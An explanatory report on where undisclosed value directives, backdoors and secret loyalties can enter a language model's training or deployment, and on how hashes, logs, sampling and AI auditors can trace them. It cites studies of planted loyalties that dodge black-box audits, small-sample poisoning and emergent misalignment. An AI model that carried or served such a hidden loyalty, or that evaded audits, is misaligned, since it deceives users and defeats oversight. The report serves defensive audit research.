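# Where hidden value instructions can enter an AI model besides its grading criteria, and what trace each route leaves

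## How a language model acquires values, and what a value directive is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the network on text and reward some of its answers above others, because they cannot write values directly into the weights. They also add written instructions when they put the model to use. Together, these steps produce fairly stable habits, such as which requests the model refuses, which side of a dispute it presents first, and which product it suggests. Here, "values" means those habits, whether or not a machine can hold a value in the full sense.

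Many contributors, including web authors, contractors, engineers and other AI models, supply the material that shapes a language model, so a value can enter at many points. Developers now train models partly against written grading criteria, which an auditor can read. Someone who wanted a model to favour a party without admitting it would therefore have reason to act at another point, and which point they chose would affect what an auditor could still find.

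This report uses one mild example throughout. An assistant that advises people on office purchases favours one company's printers whenever the choice is close. Each answer is polite, accurate in its details and defensible on its own. Nobody has told the users or the auditors about this preference.

### Pretraining

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Everyone whose published writing the developer collected helps shape this text, as do the engineers who decide what to filter out. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model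 named George W. Bush and then continued with text about an Arizona senator, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

At this stage, a model picks up values from how often and how favorably its training text mentions something. If most printer reviews on the web praise one company, the base model will tend to complete a sentence about good printers with that company's name. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with AI systems, that an attacker can plant text in public sources without access to the developer, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

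### Supervised fine-tuning

Next the developer collects demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a desired answer, and trains the network further on them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it turns a network that continues documents into one that answers questions. The network still learns by predicting the next token, but developers usually train it to predict only the answer, not the prompt. Any value a demonstration teaches is therefore in what its answer recommends or omits.

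People wrote the early demonstrations, and according to Lambert, sets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release. Large synthetic sets, in which another model writes the answers, now work best for most tasks. That model follows an instruction called the generator prompt. Lambert puts a good working size at around a million prompts. An auditor who spent a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time reading. In the printer case, the trace might be a few thousand answers scattered through such a set, each recommending the same brand for a plausible reason, or it might be one line in the generator prompt that produced them.

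### Preference labels and the reward model

Telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, so developers show two answers to the same prompt to a preference labeler, a person paid to say which is better. Labelers often work for outside vendors and follow long instructions that the vendor and developer agree on beforehand. A language model can also do the labeling, using a written principle to choose between the answers. Human labelers commonly mark their choice on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers then tend to reduce that rating to A or B, and the resulting training data doesn't include the labeler's reason.

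From the labels the developer trains a reward model, a second neural network that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers to the same prompt. The logistic function σ converts the difference between the scores, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1; e is the constant 2.718… The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability that A is preferred equals its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r gives the formula. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point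 lead gives about 88%.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction. An auditor can therefore learn nothing from a single score. To interpret the score of an answer that recommends the favoured printer, the auditor has to compare it with the score of the same answer naming another brand.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels. If labelers see pairs of answers that differ only in the brand of printer, and pick the favoured brand 60% of the time, the gap in scores that fits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. During reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Even this small gap gives answers naming the favoured brand an advantage every time the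 brand comes up, so the finished model may name it much more often than 60% of the time. Developers add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which limits the drift but doesn't remove it.

### Reinforcement learning against rubrics

Rewards can come from software checks or rubrics as well as from preference labels. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but it can't check advice or explanations. For those, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted written criteria. A grading model applies the criteria, following instructions called the grader prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the grading model returns a yes or a no for each criterion. The reward is the weight of the desirable criteria that the answer meets, plus the weight of the undesirable ones that it avoids, divided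 by the total weight with signs ignored.

A rubric for a question about printers might give 5 points for stating running costs, 3 for comparing at least two manufacturers, and −2 for inventing specifications. An answer that states the costs, mentions only one manufacturer and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, because avoiding the −2 criterion earns 2 points.

If someone adds a fourth line, worth 4 points, for recommending the favoured company, anyone who reads the rubric will see it. Rubrics and grader prompts are the easiest place to look because the grading model can't apply a criterion unless it describes what it rewards, which it does in a sentence or so of ordinary language. Demonstrations contain no such description of their purpose, and neither do preference labels, which are single letters, or a reward model's weights, which are numbers.

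The criteria can also be few enough to read in full. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria for each. That makes roughly 3,000 criteria, which would take perhaps a day to read and seconds to search for brand names. Larger sets are harder to check, particularly since models often write the rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), two OpenAI models used reference answers to produce between 7 and 20 items per prompt. Reading the criteria also cannot show whether the grading model applies them correctly. *Autorubric* calls such rewards "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", meaning that a person can understand a criterion but no program can confirm that the grading model judged it correctly. If the grading model were biased toward the brand, that bias could affect its verdicts on an innocent criterion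 such as "gives a well-reasoned recommendation".

The sequence described so far simplifies current practice. Lambert describes recent recipes in which a developer trains several specialist models separately, each with its own demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and then trains one final model to match them. He counts nine specialists for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, also Chinese. An auditor of such a model has many sets of training material to request.

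### Deployment with a system prompt

A finished model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, but its answers are also shaped by the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message and usually hidden from the user. It may include the date, a tone to adopt, or an instruction to correct some unwanted behaviour. Lambert notes that a customer can now write a system message, while the provider keeps higher-level instructions above it that it may or may not reveal. These instructions therefore come from the developer and any business that builds a product on the model.

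Here a value is written in plain words and takes effect immediately in every conversation that begins with those words. Someone can delete it just as quickly. One sentence would be enough to add the printer preference, and examining the weights would not reveal it, because the weights never changed.

### Telling a directive from a policy, an accident or a leaning

A value directive is an instruction or training signal meant to make a model favour certain values, positions or parties. A channel is a point in building or running the model where a value directive can enter, and every stage above has at least one. A tamperer is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who inserts a value directive without disclosing it.

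Developers routinely and properly issue value directives. A directive they publish is a disclosed policy. Anthropic, for example, has a model use a constitution, which is a list of written principles, to revise its own answers and choose between pairs of answers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Customers, rivals and regulators could object to the line "recommend our partner's printers where the choice is close" if it appeared in a published policy, but not if it appeared only in an unpublished generator prompt, because they wouldn't know about it.

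The definition also depends on intent, which makes it harder to apply because a model can come to favour the printers without anyone meaning it to. The web may contain more praise for them, so the model inherits a leaning from ordinary data. Or a rubric might reward answers that cite technical manuals, and training would then favour this company by accident because it publishes the best ones. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the hidden aims an AI system might pursue, separates where a motivation came from (someone inserted it, or it emerged) from what it is about. Its author thinks that a loyalty to a particular person could also arise by accident, and that something like this may have happened when Grok, xAI's chatbot, looked up Elon Musk's views before answering.

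All of these look alike to the person buying printers. Repeated questioning can measure the size of the leaning, but the size reveals little about its origin. Records can reveal more, though a given record may not settle the matter. As the same essay argues, a deliberate insertion, unlike an accident, has to enter the development process from outside, which tends to leave traces in logs, datasets, weight differences or the history of code changes. A lack of traces is weaker evidence of an accident, since it may be that nobody kept any traces or could find them. Banerjee and Aarne observe that developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, which makes it hard to trace a bias back to particular examples.

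If staff notice that a model has inherited a leaning towards their own company's products and decide to leave it alone, the case is borderline. By the definition there is no value directive, because nobody has issued an instruction or added a training signal, but an auditor would still want to see any email recording the decision.

### Secret loyalty and milder insertions

The most serious kind of inserted value is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a government, an executive or a company. This report uses "secret loyalty" only for dispositions that someone installed on purpose. The developer may also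 be deceived, as *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, makes explicit.

That essay sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own means rather than carrying out a fixed action. A loyalty is narrow on both dimensions if it works as a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the model might write a certain security flaw into code whenever the code contains a certain phrase. With the broadest kind of loyalty, the model looks for openings in every conversation and decides for itself how best to serve the principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built working examples of the narrow kind in models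 of three sizes. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time still lacked the awareness and agency for the broadest kind, but thought that this might change in the near future.

The printer preference activates fairly widely, since it needs no trigger and applies to any close decision about printers. Its range of action is tiny because it only names one brand. Whether it counts as a loyalty depends on the definition. It barely qualifies under the position paper's wording, because it quietly advances a company's interests. The essay on hidden motivations uses a narrower definition, which counts only a model that pursues the principal's interests as such. If the company switched from printers to scanners, a model loyal in this sense would start recommending scanners, while the assistant in the example would keep recommending printers.

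Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic bias as the least worrying form of subversion, below backdoors and well below full secret loyalty, because evaluators can expose it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. But their example is political bias, where evaluators already know which topics to try. Questioning would reveal the printer preference only if an evaluator thought to ask about printers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 principals deserve priority in testing, and lists another 500 to 2,000 insiders at AI companies as less urgent candidates. Neither group would include a maker of office equipment.

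Banerjee and Aarne's closest example to the printer case is a model biased towards particular securities, so that whoever planted the bias can buy first and profit as others follow the advice. They doubt that this would be profitable, because the effect on actual trades is unpredictable, regulators watch for unusual market activity, and the attacker has to time the purchases. A printer company wouldn't be trading shares, so timing and market regulators would not be obstacles. It would still face the technical effort, which Banerjee and Aarne also count against such schemes, but it would gain a little from every extra sale the advice produced.

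## What makes a trace reviewable

Suppose an auditor does think to ask about printers, finds that the assistant favours one company, and wants to know why. The developer hands over some records. A record is a reviewable artifact, one that can help settle the matter, if it passes four tests:

- Did anyone keep it?
- Can a reader understand from it what value it teaches the model?
- Is it complete, or did something outside the record also shape the model at that step?
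- Can the auditor tie it to the model that the developer actually trained or served?

A rubric line that rewards the favoured company is easy to understand, but the rubric may still fail the other tests if the developer overwrote it, used a second rubric alongside it, or started the training run with an earlier version.

### Records that pass some tests and fail others

Suppose a labeling vendor's written guideline tells labelers to ignore brand names, but a supervisor adds on a call that answers naming the favoured company are usually more helpful. The guideline survives, anyone can understand it, and the labelers did work from it. But it is incomplete, and nothing in the document shows that the supervisor added to it. An auditor might find out by interviewing labelers or by noticing that their choices don't fit the guideline.

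Deleting a generator prompt after use removes the only plain-language record of the instruction. The demonstrations generated from it may survive in full, and the developer may be able to show that it trained on them. An auditor can count the brand names in those demonstrations and find that one company appears too often, but can't tell from the count whether a line in the deleted prompt caused this or the model that wrote the demonstrations already tended to favor that company.

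Nobody can recreate such a record afterwards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note on secret loyalties, recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, partly so that auditors can use it after training. Its author argues that if auditors turn out to need a complete record, companies may have to start building the tracking system well before the danger arrives.

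The training file on record may also not be the one the developer used. An engineer might archive a clean set of demonstrations and train the model on a copy with a few thousand printer answers added. Anyone can read the archived file, but it doesn't contain the added answers, so an auditor's conclusions from it don't apply to the model that was trained.

A weight file has the opposite problem. The developer can preserve the file and show that the model it serves uses those exact weights, but no passage in the file mentions printers. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), which includes a prototype for verifying a checkpoint's identity, acknowledges that such a check doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does.

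### Readable is not the same as read

Even a file that passes all four tests is no protection until somebody reads it, and most training files are too long to read whole. An auditor can read a random sample instead. If a fraction p of the items are planted, each draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one planted item is therefore

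1 − (1 − p)^n

In the most diluted training set in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 3.125% of the items, or one in 32, were poisoned. A random sample of 100 items has about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned item, and a person could read that sample in an afternoon.

If 250 planted documents are mixed into 10 million, the same sample of 100 has about a 0.25% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 120,000 documents, which at a minute each is a year of full-time work.

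The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the other documents were as long as the planted ones, the auditor would need to read nearly 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding a planted one. Sampling therefore becomes less useful as training sets grow, because the tamperer doesn't need to plant more documents.

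Gibberish after a trigger is a crude behaviour, though, and subtler ones may take more examples. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that a simple backdoor needed no more than 900 training samples, while the loyalty to a politician needed the full file of about 60,000 conversations. The more examples a tamperer plants, the easier it is for an auditor to catch the tampering by sampling.

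The auditor also has to recognise a planted item on seeing it. If that happens with probability q, then qp replaces p in the formula. With p at 3.125%, an auditor who recognises one planted item in ten has about a 27% chance of success with 100 items, down from 96%. An auditor can also mistake other items for planted ones. When a language model rated 100 conversations from that same diluted set for how concerning they were, only one of the three that got the top rating was planted.

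Those planted conversations encouraged political violence, which most readers would notice, but the printer answers are polite and defensible. If there are 3,000 of them in a million demonstrations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and the auditor will almost certainly not notice anything wrong with it. Counting brand mentions across the whole file would work much better than reading a sample, but only if the auditor already suspects the answers about printers.

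The formula also applies only if the sample is random and the developer can't alter the file after learning which items the auditor wants. Cryptography can help guard against such alterations.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file contains one sentence or a million demonstrations. Changing a single comma produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the developer recorded a file's hash before training and the auditor's copy has the same hash, the two files are identical.

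That conclusion holds only if the recorded hash can be trusted. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a system for documenting what a locally run model did, notes that the security of the comparison depends on how the expected hash was obtained. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match. A match also doesn't show who wrote the file, whether its contents are honest, or whether any model trained on it.

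Hashes also can't be used to compare meanings. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a slightly reworded text has a different hash even if it means the same thing. An auditor who finds one planted printer answer can use its hash to look for exact copies, but not for paraphrases. If the developer logged the hash of a generator prompt and then deleted the prompt, the auditor could confirm that a copy on somebody's laptop was genuine. Without such a copy, the auditor could not recover the wording from the hash.

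A hash tree lets an auditor check one item in a dataset without seeing the rest, whereas checking a single hash of the whole dataset requires every item. The developer hashes each item, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes such a tree for labeled audio recordings. Changing one label changes the top hash, and the training program stops if the top hash doesn't match the one on record. To check that an item belongs to a set of 10 million, an auditor needs only the roughly 24 hashes that link it to the top. The developer can therefore publish the top hash, let the auditor choose item numbers at random, and hand over only those items. The developer can't substitute cleaner items, because their hashes wouldn't lead to the published top hash.

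To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a secret private key to produce a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Developers often sign a manifest, a list of files and their hashes, so that one signature covers a whole model or dataset. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing system, attaches a manifest to a signature and logs the signer's identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs models and checks their signatures against a claimed identity.

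A valid signature lets an auditor know whom to ask about a file, but it doesn't show that the signer was honest or had even read the file. An engineer with authority to sign can sign a dataset full of printer answers. In guidance written with other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the new version. If someone added the printer answers after the original was signed, the revision would then carry that person's signature, unless they had used a colleague's stolen key.

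An append-only log preserves the order of events. People can add entries, but they can't alter or remove old ones without leaving evidence, because the log's current hash depends on every earlier entry. Anyone who saved an older hash can check that the entries up to that point haven't changed. If a developer logs a dataset's top hash before training, it can't later invent a clean dataset and claim to have logged that one, but the log doesn't prove that the developer trained on the logged dataset.

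The best-known logs of this kind record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a protocol document from the internet standards body IETF, these logs let interested parties, particularly those named in a certificate, detect a bad one, but don't prevent anyone from issuing it. A bank can watch for certificates in its own name, but a rival printer manufacturer watching a log of training data would see only hashes and couldn't tell that one of them covered answers steering customers away from its products. Logs also omit anything that nobody entered in them.

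### Tying a dataset to the weights

A developer could hash, sign and log a dataset and still train on a different one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues that recording where data came from on a blockchain, an append-only log shared among many computers, doesn't prove what the training set contained. Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive as a routine check, and small variations in hardware would keep the weights from matching exactly. An auditor can check a run in pieces, though, so the survey seems too pessimistic when it concludes that checking weights against a training process is infeasible even in principle.

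*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers hand over the data, the training settings and the checkpoints saved during training. An auditor can then retrain from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the result is close enough to the reported weights. Another test needs less computation. A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just seen, so each checkpoint should show this effect most strongly for the data immediately before it. For a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the tests that needed no retraining would take about 1.3% of the original training computation.

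A dishonest developer might try to forge the transcript. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing examples in a training log with others that change the weights in almost the same way, so that the log looks valid even though it lists data the developer never used. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the order of the training data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one example afterwards produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

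These methods are better at catching large lies than small ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items will almost certainly pass, and that their method can't detect inserted backdoors. Testing what a model has memorised doesn't reveal secretly added data either, because the auditor can't test examples that the developer withheld. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training material as it trains.

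*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead builds the record during training. At each update, the software adds an entry to a signed, append-only chain. The entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data. The software replays a random share of updates, 1% in the experiments, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. An auditor can later check whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests with undeclared data, the system almost always detected tampering at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. In the main multi-processor tests, on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer.

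The sampling formula also applies to the replays. Replaying 1% of updates would by itself catch tampering spread over 300 updates about 95% of the time, but tampering confined to ten updates only about 10% of the time. The practical version also depends on a sealed program running on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is an insider at a well-equipped developer. And if the printer answers are in the declared dataset, the record will correctly show that the model trained on them.

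An auditor still has to confirm that the trained model is the one answering customers. A company that downloads a model can check its files against a signed manifest, but someone using a model through a website sees only its answers. A Forethought note lists preventing swaps of a widely deployed model's weights or prompt as a security measure separate from tracking its data. Its author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies didn't yet prevent such swaps reliably. If so, an auditor could verify every record of a model's training while customers were talking to a different model.

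## Supervised demonstrations

Suppose a user in a demonstration file asks which printer would suit a ten-person office, and the answer suggests the favoured company's mid-range laser model because its toner is cheap. The claim about the toner is true, and the exchange contains no instruction to prefer the company. An honest file could easily contain the same answer.

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, including the company's name. Consider the point in an answer where a brand has to appear and the choice is close. If a share f of the demonstrations name the favoured company there, and the model gives that name probability q, the average training loss at that point is

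−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

with all the other brands treated as one alternative. The loss is smallest when q equals f. If four companies make equally good printers and 80% of the demonstrations name one of them, training pulls the model from about 25% towards 80%. The preference exists only as that 80%, so nobody can see it by reading one answer.

The model also applies the preference to questions that weren't in the file. The demonstrations describe different offices and give different reasons for the choice (cheap toner, quiet running, a good repair network), so they have almost nothing in common except the brand. A change to the weights that favours the brand in all of them lowers the loss more than a change that helps with only one. When someone later asks about a printer for a dental clinic, the model uses many of the same weights.

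Models also pick up values this way from ordinary datasets, without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of instruction-following demonstrations. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers. During training, the researchers repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way as the models trained on them. Among the demonstrations closest in subject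 to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Later training doesn't necessarily undo this. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two standard datasets mostly preserved the stances, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side. There were exceptions, including a method that raised support on climate change by 27 points. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares released Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and demonstrations. Both behaved similarly on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, although the team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models. A value planted in the demonstrations could therefore reach customers even if no later stage reinforced it.

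### An audit of a planted loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the most direct test so far of whether an auditor would catch such a value. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of the openly available model Qwen-2.5-Instruct (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In about two-thirds, the assistant encouraged a user with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit a particular politician. In the rest it refused, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the action would have helped a different politician.

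Models of all three sizes learned the loyalty about equally well. In 200 new conversations with an extreme supporter of the politician, the smallest model showed it 70.0% of the time, the middle one 69.5% and the largest 70.0%. The models showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views weren't extreme, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. On everyday conversations, their predictions barely differed from those of the original models. A language model judged the conversations and agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 test cases. All five errors were false positives, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

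Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, with no access to the weights. They used five static techniques, so called because the auditor prepares the prompts in advance:

- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad
- prompting it without the usual chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

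Each technique used ten prompts, run three times each. Across all techniques, this gives 150 responses per model at each level of auditor knowledge. The table shows how many of the 150 revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
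| The politician, but not the situation | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Both the politician and the situation | 7 | 20 | 25 |

Under the judge's instructions, a response counted as a detection only if it identified the right politician, situation and behaviour. The instructions were this strict because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. A person then checked every response the judge flagged. The last row is closer to confirmation than discovery, since the auditor already knew everything there was to find.

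Knowing the situation didn't help. Most of the prompts asked the model to describe its loyalty, but training had taught it to act in a certain way, which a model can do without being able to describe it. An auditor who knows the situation might do better to stage it and observe how the model acts.

Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic, stages situations by having one language model hold whole conversations with another. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 of these conversations per model at each level of knowledge. Petri's scores for the trained models stayed close to those for untrained ones until it was given both the politician and the situation. When it was given both, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of the conversations with the trained models. But they also saw it in 70% of the conversations with the *untrained* 1.5-billion-parameter model, which evidently helped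 extremists regardless of whom they supported.

An auditor therefore has to compare politicians, because seeing the behaviour is not enough to establish a loyalty. The 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty to four other politicians in 4–8% of responses when they were substituted into the static prompts, against 18% for the politician it was actually loyal to. An auditor could test every plausible principal this way, but testing 25 principals in 100 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations.

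These failures partly reflect how narrow the trained behaviour was. It appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the training data, so the auditor sometimes had little to see. The models were also small by current standards, and 20 conversations give only a rough estimate of a rate. Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box methods, which might do better. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found signs of a model's fine-tuning in its internal activity.

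### Language models as dataset reviewers

The training file was much more revealing than the models. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on the planted conversations mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. The loyalty persisted, with activation rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% as the share of planted conversations fell. They then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. Its instructions didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

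| Poison fraction | Rated 5 | Planted among these | Share planted | Lift over chance | Odds of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 5.7 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 9.6 | 1 in 450 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 10.7 | 1 in 11 |

The lift is the share planted divided by the poison fraction. It measures how much better the monitor did than random selection. The last column gives the chance that the same number of conversations, picked at random, would include at least as many planted ones.

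These counts are tiny. The bottom row depends on a single conversation, and if the monitor had given it a 4, the lift would have been zero. A 95% confidence interval for one in three runs from about 6% to 79%, so the lift could be anywhere between 2 and 25. The rising lift is therefore not evidence that the monitor improves as the planted material gets rarer. The results at the two higher fractions are better evidence that it can pick out planted conversations, because neither is likely to be luck.

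The monitor gave the top rating to exactly two ordinary conversations in every mixture, a false alarm rate of about 2%. The planted share of top-rated conversations fell because there was less planted material to find. The monitor also missed many planted conversations. A random hundred would contain about 12, 6 and 3 on average, and the monitor gave the top rating to 5, 3 and 1, though some of the others may have received a 4.

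If those rates held in a larger file, with 3,000 such conversations hidden in a million, the monitor would catch 40% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. Roughly one flagged conversation in 18 would be planted, which would still be useful because a person could read 18 conversations in an hour. However, nothing in the printer answers would lead the monitor to give them any score but 1.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could detect harmful fine-tuning when every example in the harmful datasets passed content moderation. They studied fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model on their own data. Claude Sonnet 4 audited eight models the researchers had fine-tuned for harmful purposes and five they had fine-tuned for ordinary ones, 20 times each. At a threshold that allowed false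 alarms in 1% of audits of the ordinary models, the auditor caught 1.4% of the harmful cases by questioning the models, 23.1% by reading examples from the data, and 56.2% with every tool available. The data helped partly because the auditor could use it to decide what to ask the model.

One dataset was 99% ordinary, and reading a few examples seldom exposed it. The auditor caught it when other language models summarised every part of the file and combined the summaries. More tools didn't always help. Reading data and questioning models together gave 20.3%, slightly less than reading data alone. With only 100 audits of ordinary models, a 1% limit on false alarms allows just one, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

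This kind of reviewer also reads text that the tamperer may have written to influence it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

Both experiments asked the reviewing model to look for danger, but to detect the printer recommendations, it would be better to ask what each answer in the file recommends and count the results. Bhatia and colleagues did something similar when they measured the stances in WildChat and Alpaca, and the direction of those stances matched that of the values the models learned. They chose their 11 topics beforehand, but an auditor could count every recommended product without deciding in advance which ones to look for. The count would include many companies that are popular for good reasons, so the auditor would then have to find out why the printer company was among them.

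### Simple and complex values

A simple backdoor took fewer than 900 training samples to install, while the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger used the same training method for both, so the gap is most likely due to the loyalty being more complex. The backdoor only required the model to respond to one fixed sentence with another. The loyalty required it to recognise extreme views expressed in many ways, tell one politician from others, and respond suitably to whatever the user proposed.

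Those totals exaggerate the difference, though, because the quick backdoor was easy to notice. At around 1,000 samples, the model produced the set sentence in 21% of conversations without the trigger, and it took 16,000 samples to bring that rate down to 1%. By that figure, the loyalty took about four times as much data as a similarly discreet backdoor.

Keeping the loyalty discreet also took extra examples. A version trained without the refusals showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians. The refusals are therefore evidence too, because thousands of conversations that distinguish one politician from his peers would look strange in a general-purpose training file, even to a reader who saw only the harmless ones.

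This helps an auditor who is worried about a model that schemes for a government. It helps less in the printer case, because preferring one brand whenever the choice is close is nearly as simple as a backdoor and doesn't need a trigger. Nobody has measured how many examples it takes to teach a model such a preference, but the number could well be closer to 900 than to 60,000.

### Examples that pass inspection one at a time

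Training can also produce behaviour that none of the examples in the file show. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. When the more capable GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

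The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer as well as its content. A reviewer who read only the answers would find the same code in both files and couldn't tell which was dangerous.

A security expert would at least object to the flawed code, but other training files contain less to object to. Betley and colleagues also trained models on number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil. They left that instruction out of the file, though the file did contain suspicious numbers such as 666. The trained models still showed some misalignment, mainly when the test questions resembled the training format. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on demonstrations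 of gaming the scoring on low-stakes tasks led to unrelated misbehaviour, even though the researchers had removed every harmful answer.

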